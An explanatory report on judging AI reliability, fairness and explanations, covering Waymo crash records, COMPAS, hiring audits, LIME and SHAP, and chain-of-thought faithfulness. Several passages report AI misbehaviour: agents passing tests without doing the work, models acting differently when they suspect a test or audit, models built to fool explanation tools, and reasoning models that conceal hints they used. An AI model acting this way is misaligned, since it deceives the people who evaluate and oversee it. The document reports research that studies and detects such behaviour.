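Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bank can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The figure of 300 matches METR's estimate of how many tasks it would need. To show that an agent misreads fewer than one payslip in 1,000, the bank needs about 3,000 payslips without an error. If the agent makes one error, the bank needs about 4,700 in total.

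A good system can easily fail such a test. An agent that misread one payslip in 2,000 would have half the error rate the bank allows, but only about a 22 per cent chance of reading 3,000 payslips without an error. An agent that misread one in 10,000 would pass about 74 per cent of the time.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that someone notices every failure. Testing a system on 3,000 payslips from one employer, all in the same format, shows little about how it handles payslips from other employers. Asking a model one question 3,000 times shows only how it answers that question.

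No one can run enough trials to measure the rarest failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Engineers in industries like aviation therefore also analyse how each part could fail and what would happen next. This is much harder for a language model, because nobody can yet list all the ways it might fail.

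### What driving records show

Self-driving cars have the largest public safety record of any AI system that acts in the physical world. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving a convincing record would take. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no more deadly, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were somewhat safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

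The best independent study of an AI system's actual record comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's robotaxis drove about 50 million miles with no one at the wheel. They found no fatal crashes. But with so few miles, they could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a death rate of 6 per 100 million miles (3 divided by 50 million), five times that of human drivers.

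Ordinary crashes are common enough to allow a much clearer comparison. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, 64 crashes are consistent with a true Waymo rate of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate.

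The comparison depended partly on judgment. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every incident and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that this was true of only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from all companies. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a lower standard than a careful driver would set. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the cars had driven few miles.

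Waymo's own record now covers more than five times as many miles. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. They show 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes. Combined with the 82 per cent reduction, that implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. The institute's study found a reduction of 81 per cent on the earlier miles, which makes Waymo's figure more credible.

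Public trust has been much lower than this record might suggest. In a survey by the American Automobile Association in early 2025, about six in ten American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 13 per cent said they would trust one. Waymo has driven most of its miles since then. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from an association of state road safety officials, criticizes people for expecting self-driving cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. But the survey asked about self-driving cars in general, and only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so the public has no comparable record for other companies' cars.

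The good record also has gaps. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to Sataua, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone six days earlier, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. No one was hurt. No one could have predicted this from the institute's study, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years it covered.

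The ban is compatible with the crash figures, because a low average crash rate does little to show whether Waymo has fixed a known fault. Waymo's cars share software, so when three of them make the same mistake in the same place, the most likely cause is a fault in the whole fleet. California had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, but they kept entering construction zones even after Waymo tried to correct the problem.

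### Why test results may not carry over to use

A system can meet conditions that its record does not cover, such as freeways, and the people it serves can also change. Suppose the loan model is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 70 per cent of self-employed ones. If the supplier tests it on a sample that is 90 per cent salaried, its accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent. At a branch where only 40 per cent of applicants are salaried, the same model is right 80 per cent of the time. A bank that knows the accuracy for each group can do this calculation before it buys the model. It also needs those figures to judge whether the model is fair.

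An independent test of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found it less accurate than its developer had reported. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, had reported that its model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found a figure of 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Differences in how the two sides defined sepsis may explain part of the gap. Epic has since revised the model, but hundreds of hospitals were using the earlier version before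 anyone outside the company had published a test on this scale.

Updates raise a different problem, because a system's track record comes from earlier versions. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua quotes, points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven in the past are an uncertain guide to how today's cars will perform. A bank that uses a model over the internet may not control when the model changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The newer model may well be better, but 3,000 payslips processed without error by the old one would not show that. The bank could keep a set of files with known answers and test the model on them after every update.

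Test scores can also be too high because a model has seen the questions. Language models learn from vast amounts of online text, which may include published tests and their answers. Kelly and colleagues therefore released only 112 of their 544 questions. Texas A&M (2026) describes the same precaution for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. But keeping questions secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them, as researchers did with τ-bench, so users have to trust whoever runs the test.

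Even new questions can overestimate a model's ability if they resemble the tasks it trained on. METR notes that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, which makes it hard to write graded tasks that do not overestimate performance in real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that depends on judgment, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Naam had to convert scores from another index to get the benchmark estimates,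 so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, and some models have stated this suspicion during evaluations. Suppose a supplier tests an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and the agent never tries to get out. The agent may be safe, or it may behave well only when it suspects a test, and the results would be the same in both cases. More trials of the same kind would not settle the question, because the rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests and in use.

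### Outputs that people can check on their own

Some outputs need no such record, because people can check each one directly. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean. Every step is written in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, whether the author is a famous mathematician or a model that is usually wrong. Kelly and colleagues mention two recent examples: a reported Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow.

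A model can be less reliable when a trustworthy checker verifies its work. If a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 100 and its attempts are independent, 300 attempts will produce at least one valid proof about 95 per cent of the time, and the checker will reject the failures. The model then only has to be capable of finding a valid proof, and its inconsistency only increases the time and computing power needed.

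People still have to trust the checker, which is easier if the part that enforces the rules is small enough for experts to inspect. They must also make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. If a bank proved that its software never charges more interest than the law allows, but someone had entered the wrong legal limit, the software could still charge too much.

Programmers often judge an agent's code by running automatic tests, but these can miss errors because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. An agent can also pass tests without doing the work. METR searches its own results for such tricks, and human reviewers examine the runs it flags. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

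The loan officer can check some of an agent's work in this way. She can compare an income figure with the payslip it came from, and a simple program can confirm that the monthly figures add up to the annual total. Neither check can show whether the applicant will repay. To judge that prediction, the bank has to rely on how often the model has been right about similar applicants.

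## How can an AI system's decisions be shown to be equitable?

Anyone who claims that an AI system's decisions are equitable has to say which measure of fairness they mean, because the common measures usually conflict. They also need separate evidence for each group, and that evidence is weakest for small groups. Asking people whether a decision seemed fair is a poor substitute, since their answers depend heavily on whether the decision favored them.

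### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the bank checks how its loan model treats two groups of 1,000 applicants, A and B, such as men and women or two ethnic groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B 600 would, so the groups' base rates are 80 and 60 per cent. The table applies four common measures of group fairness. A "positive" is an approval, so a false positive is a loan to someone who will default.

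| Measure | What it means | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants whom the model approves | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom it approves | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would default whom it approves | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Predictive value | Share of approved applicants who would repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |

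The supplier can truthfully call this model fair, because in both groups applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. But the model also approves fewer people from group B and rejects a much larger share of that group's applicants who would default, so a critic can truthfully call it unfair. It is debatable whether these rejections harm those applicants, because a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

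The bank could fill in only part of this table from its own records. It knows whom it approved and eventually learns who repaid, so it can calculate the approval rates and predictive values. The true and false positive rates also depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bank could estimate this by lending to a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, but it would have to absorb the extra defaults.

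### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these measures became widely known through COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared two years of scores with later arrest records. The table shows the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts both medium and high scores as high risk. A "positive" now means a high-risk score, so a false positive harms the person who gets it.

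| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because it wrongly rated them high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants rated high risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups, as the last row shows. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes a related defence by Flores and colleagues, who found that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sides were correct on the measures they used, but those measures were different.

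Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still unequal at a higher cutoff and showed that this inequality was unavoidable.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation, which is easiest to follow with the loan model. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the true positive rate and *v* the predictive value. Out of *N* applicants, the model approves *t* × *p* × *N* who would repay. For each of them it also approves (1 − *v*)/*v* who would default. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the number of all would-be defaulters, (1 − *p*) × *N*, gives:

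false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

- Group A: 0.8/0.2 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.40
- Group B: 0.6/0.4 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.9 = 0.15

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from the base rates. If the supplier improved the model for group A until its false positive rate was also 15 per cent, the model would approve 720 people who would repay and 30 who would not. The predictive value for group A would then be 96 per cent, against 90 per cent for group B, so an approval would no longer indicate the same chance of repayment in both groups.

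In the Florida data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Even if COMPAS had had a predictive value of 61 per cent (its overall figure) for both groups and had caught 63 per cent of reoffenders in each, the equation would give false positive rates of about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

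Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They asked for calibration within each group, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 would repay. They also asked that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who would default. Call these two averages *y* and *x*. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate:

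- Group A: 0.8*y* + 0.2*x* = 0.8, so *x* = 4(1 − *y*)
- Group B: 0.6*y* + 0.4*x* = 0.6, so *x* = 1.5(1 − *y*)

Both lines can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means that the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that meeting the three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with human loan officers would not remove the conflict.

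### Choosing a measure

A claim that a model is fair therefore means little unless it specifies how fairness was measured. Data cannot settle which measure to use, because people want different things from a loan decision. An applicant who would repay has most reason to care about the true positive rate. The bank cares about predictive value, since defaults cost it money. Someone who thinks group B repays less often because employers have underpaid its members may want equal approval rates, so that the bank does not add to the injustice.

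Data can show the consequences of each choice. To approve 80 per cent of both groups, the bank would have to lend to at least 200 people in group B who would default, even with a perfect model. Whether equal approval rates justify those defaults is a question about values. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The base rates may also be distorted. ProPublica could count arrests but not crimes, and police may arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct. If they do, even a tool that predicts arrests perfectly would reproduce that unequal treatment.

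People's views of what is fair depend on why they think a gap in accuracy between groups exists. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer. Participants preferred a joint system that was equally accurate for two racial groups when separate models for each group were also equally accurate. When one group's separate model was more accurate, they often thought it fairer for the joint system to keep that difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether a shortage of data on one group made people more or less willing to accept the gap. The researchers recruited largely through a computer science department, student housing and data science groups, so their participants may not think as patients do.

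### Why small groups get the weakest assurance

A bank that has chosen its measure still needs enough cases to estimate it. If *r* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For a rate near one half, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 10 points with 100. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

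The precision of a measured rate depends on how many cases it is calculated from, which can be far fewer than the number of applicants. If group B had only 100 applicants, its false positive rate would be calculated from the roughly 40 who would default. An observed rate of 15 per cent would then be compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 26 per cent. Groups also shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics. Dividing 1,000 applicants by two sexes, four ethnic groups and three age bands leaves an average of about 42 in each subgroup.

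Some fairness research relies on similarly small numbers. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one comparison of true positive rates by race, for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, includes groups with only 43 and 31 patients who returned. The study also ran the same models under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. One analysis covered 60 verdicts on whether a gap between groups was below 5 points. Changing the settings reversed six of the 17 verdicts where the margin of error included the 5-point limit, and none of the other 43.

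An audit that measures only the overall failure rate can miss a minority that the system serves badly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that is allowed to fail in at most 5 per cent of cases. It fails in 2 per cent of cases for most people but in 15 per cent for a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of all cases, so its overall failure rate is 2.1 per cent. This system would pass an audit of 400 random cases 85 per cent of the time and an audit of 1,600 almost every time, because a larger sample only measures the overall rate more precisely. The smaller audit would include about four cases from the subgroup, which the paper counts as no evidence about how the system treats it.

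Suppose a subgroup makes up 1 per cent of cases and gets acceptable service. An auditor sampling at random would need 31,200 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of certifying that the service is acceptable, and only about 312 of those cases would come from the subgroup. If she could sample the subgroup directly, she could skip most of the other cases.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose the bank refuses half of all applicants, including all four from a small religious community. Without bias, all four would be refused about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), which is above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap in about 9 per cent of runs when the subgroup had five people and 95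 per cent when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a clear result as unresolved. Where someone suspects harm, it suggests examining how the system makes decisions, which information it uses and how group membership could affect the outcome.

### What a legally required bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit reports what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool advances, then divides each share by the highest one to get an "impact ratio". American employment regulators, as a rule of thumb, take a ratio below four-fifths to suggest discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

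The loan model would have an impact ratio of 60/80, or 0.75, so it would fail the four-fifths rule even though its true positive rates and predictive values are equal across groups. A hiring tool could pass the rule while rejecting many of the best candidates from one group, if it advanced enough others from that group.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these summaries and found 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. They cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But many applicants do not state their sex or ethnicity, and they show that this missing information could often hide a failure. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and rejects another 20 people who did not state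 their sex. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.67.

Gerchick and colleagues also object that some audits used "test data" instead of records from an employer's own hiring. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", partly because its reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate.

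### Auditing language models with matched applications

Auditors of language models can overcome the shortage of cases by writing their own. They write pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's name, which suggests a race or sex, and see whether the model treats them differently. Economists developed this method to test human employers. It doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well or repaid the loan, but it detects only one kind of unfairness, the different treatment of otherwise identical applicants. A model that misjudges self-employed people would pass even if most of group B were self-employed, because it would misjudge both applications in a pair equally.

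Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 such pairs for real entry-level jobs and asked them whether to call each applicant back. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, called back applicants with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A similar experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. The older generation consists of a single model, which limits the comparison between generations.

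These gaps are small, but they can affect millions of people when a screening tool is widely used. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 an American judge ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

A further audit, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found no clear bias. It sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The two audits shared only one model, so their results do not contradict each other. In lending and triage, Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests were also too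 imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one that an earlier study reported.

The design of the audit affected the results at least as much as race did. Appearing first in the list raised candidates by about a tenth of a place in the rankings, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. When all four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the researchers disguised the audit by varying the quality of the applications and balancing it across races. An obvious audit may therefore show only how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being audited.

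Vohra and Ravikiran almost drew a false conclusion from one part of their study, where an apparent racial gap of 0.32 shrank to 0.01 once they compared names on the same applications. They recommend that auditors use several question formats, check that each group gets equivalent applications, and plant a known bias to see whether the audit detects it.

The wording of the job advertisement can also affect a model's decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested models that anyone can download, and told them applicants' race or sex outright. Advertisements with inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about "cultural fit" led them to favour white ones. An employer could miss both effects by auditing with only one style of advertisement, or by averaging results over several styles, since the effects could cancel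 out.

### What makes a decision seem fair

The bank might instead ask applicants whether it treated them fairly. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested what such answers depend on. They told 579 workers on an online marketplace for small tasks that an algorithm was deciding who would get a qualification for better-paid work. Some workers read that its error rates were similar for all groups. Others read that it was wrong far more often for some groups, for instance for 10.7 per cent of women and 2.6 per cent of men. Each worker then learned that he or she had passed or failed, a result the researchers had assigned at random.

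Failing lowered ratings of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered them by only 0.40. By these estimates, people who passed under a biased algorithm would rate it about 0.6 points fairer than people who failed under an unbiased one. Ratings dropped even among workers who had expected to fail, who had less reason than those expecting to pass to take a fail as evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes.

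Publishing details of how the algorithm worked did not significantly change the average fairness rating, but it made people react about half a point more strongly to unequal error rates. This suggests that openness can bring perceived fairness closer to measured fairness. The evidence is tentative because this was one of ten such interactions that Wang and colleagues tested, and the true effect could be close to zero.

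Explanations can also change how fair a system seems even when its recommendations stay the same. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations, which tended to mistake female professors for teachers and male teachers for professors. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words related to the job, while others saw explanations that highlighted words revealing the person's gender. The first group rated the system's fairness at 3.53 on a five-point scale, and the second group rated it at 2.54.

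People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overruled it in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for those who gave it the highest, but they were no better at spotting its mistakes. Neither type of explanation made decisions more accurate, but both changed how unevenly the errors affected women and men. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19 percentage points more often than male ones. This gap fell to about 10 points when the explanations highlighted gendered words and grew when they highlighted job-related words, even though the job-related version seemed fairer.

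Perceived fairness partly matched measured fairness in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but contradicted it in the one by Schoeffer and colleagues. Explanations may be more useful when they give people information about fairness itself. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations pointing out racial bias in an AI's parole recommendations slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

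### Fairwashing

If people judge a system by its explanation, an organisation can make an unfair system look fair by choosing what to explain. *Fairwashing* (2019) named this practice and demonstrated it with an algorithm that searches for simple sets of rules that agree with the original model in most cases but score better on a measure of fairness. The organisation can then present those rules as a summary of how its model works.

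A summary of a model's decisions can be highly accurate and still leave out all the discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves only applicants who earn more than £30,000, but refuses 50 of them because they belong to group B. If there are 1,000 applicants in total, the rule "approve anyone who earns more than £30,000" matches the model's decision in 950 cases, or 95 per cent, and fails only for the 50 people the model discriminated against.

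Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading summary made for one set of people also worked for others, and could carry over to other models. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

A bank's letter to a single applicant can hide discrimination. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. Instead, it tells her that she would have got it if her income were twice as high. Both statements may be true, but only the first would give her grounds to contest the decision. The bank may mislead her unintentionally, because explanation tools can produce different reasons for the same decision.

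Statistics can also be reported selectively. The supplier of the loan model could publish its predictive values, which are equal, and leave out its approval rates. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or the version of a model that gives the best-looking figures.

To find the 50 unfair refusals, an auditor could take everyone who earns more than £30,000 and compare the approval rates of the two groups. She would need the model's actual decisions, not the bank's account of them. She would also need some assurance, perhaps a cryptographic proof, that the decisions came from the model the bank really uses.

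## What do explanations reveal about how a model decides?

Explanations reveal some of what influenced a model's output, which often helps people predict what it will do in similar cases. They can also leave out important influences, and people can tell when this has happened only by comparing the explanation with how the model behaves.

### How LIME explains one decision

A bank that buys a loan model often can't inspect its workings, but it can send the model applications and record the scores. LIME, a tool that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, needs nothing more. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 60 per cent chance of repaying. LIME explains the score in five steps:

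1. Make many altered copies of her application, with different incomes, debts and so on.
2. Run each copy through the model and record its score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from her real application.
4. Fit a simple formula to the weighted results, such as score = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × debts.
5. Report *b* and *c* as the influence of income and debts on her score.

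The weight is usually exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. Step 4 finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that minimise the weighted sum of the squared differences between the model's scores and the formula's.

The choice of σ can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the model scores everyone who earns under £30,000 at 60 per cent and everyone else at 90 per cent, and the applicant earns £29,000. If LIME tried incomes of £27,000, £28,000, £29,000, £30,000 and £31,000 with equal weights, the best straight line would rise by 9 points per £1,000. If it tried incomes from £19,000 to £39,000 in steps of £5,000, the line would rise by 1.8 points per £1,000. Income would seem five times as influential in the first explanation as in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same. Neither slope would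 show that earning another £1,000 would raise the applicant's score by 30 points.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, assigns each fact in an application a share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. A fact's share is the average change in the score when that fact is added, taken over every order in which the facts could be added.

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) extends this approach to language models. It describes a tool that alters the words in a prompt, measures how much the output changes and colours each word by its estimated influence.

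Atf and Lewis note that most explanation methods work after the fact and generally do not describe causes. If LIME gives a loan applicant's income a large weight, the model's score tends to rise with income. This does not mean that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay, or that the model calculates anything like LIME's formula.

### Models that people can read directly

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should avoid this problem by using models simple enough to read. If an explanation matched a model in every case, the bank could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some applicants, and the bank may not know which.

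Against the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, Rudin argued that the difference is often negligible when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or previous convictions. Her best-known example, a set of three rules that uses the Florida data from the COMPAS dispute, was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

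The rules may be unfair. They treat young men differently from young women, but anyone can see this and object to it without wondering whether an explanation has left it out.

Rudin's argument applies well to the bank's loan model, which uses a few facts about each applicant. It does not help much with the loan officer's chat assistant, because no one knows how to write a short list of rules that can answer questions about any document. People also cannot read a simple model if it has hundreds of rules or if the supplier keeps the rules secret.

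### Explanations that hide a model's bias

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a supplier could design a model to deceive these tools. The altered copies often look unlike any real person. One might describe a 19-year-old with 20 years of credit history. So the researchers trained a detector to recognise such copies and attached it to a biased model. In a test on German credit data, the combined system judged real applicants by their sex but the copies by a harmless rule. LIME learns only from the copies, so its explanations mostly described the harmless rule. SHAP was also fooled, though less easily. Volkswagen used the same trick with engine software that reduced emissions only during official tests.

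Later methods made this attack harder. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) used more realistic copies, which are hard for a detector to distinguish from real applications. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) developed a way to identify when a model treats an explanation tool's queries differently from ordinary ones.

An explanation can mislead people even if the model behaves the same way for everyone who queries it. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used a model for bail decisions that relied on race and sex. They produced explanations that matched most of its decisions but left out race and sex, mentioning only factors correlated with them. People with a background in law or criminal justice were much more willing to trust the model after seeing these explanations than after seeing ones that named race and sex.

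More realistic copies do not solve this problem, because the misleading explanation predicts most of the model's decisions. It resembles the fairwashing rule that matched 95 per cent of a bank's decisions and missed only the discriminatory ones. A better check is to submit applications that differ only in race or sex.

### Planting a hint in a question

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, so it is not necessarily a record of how the model reached its answer. Other influences may affect the answer without appearing in the explanation. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what produced the output.

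Researchers can test faithfulness by adding an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023, using early models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one version, they showed the model worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). This could lead the model to choose (A) for a new question, but its written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds.

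In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

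Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little relation to model size. The table gives the results for each type of hint, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4 and by a second method that searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to three other models.

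| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
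| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's view, while Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that writes "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then answers C has mentioned the hint without disclosing that it used it.

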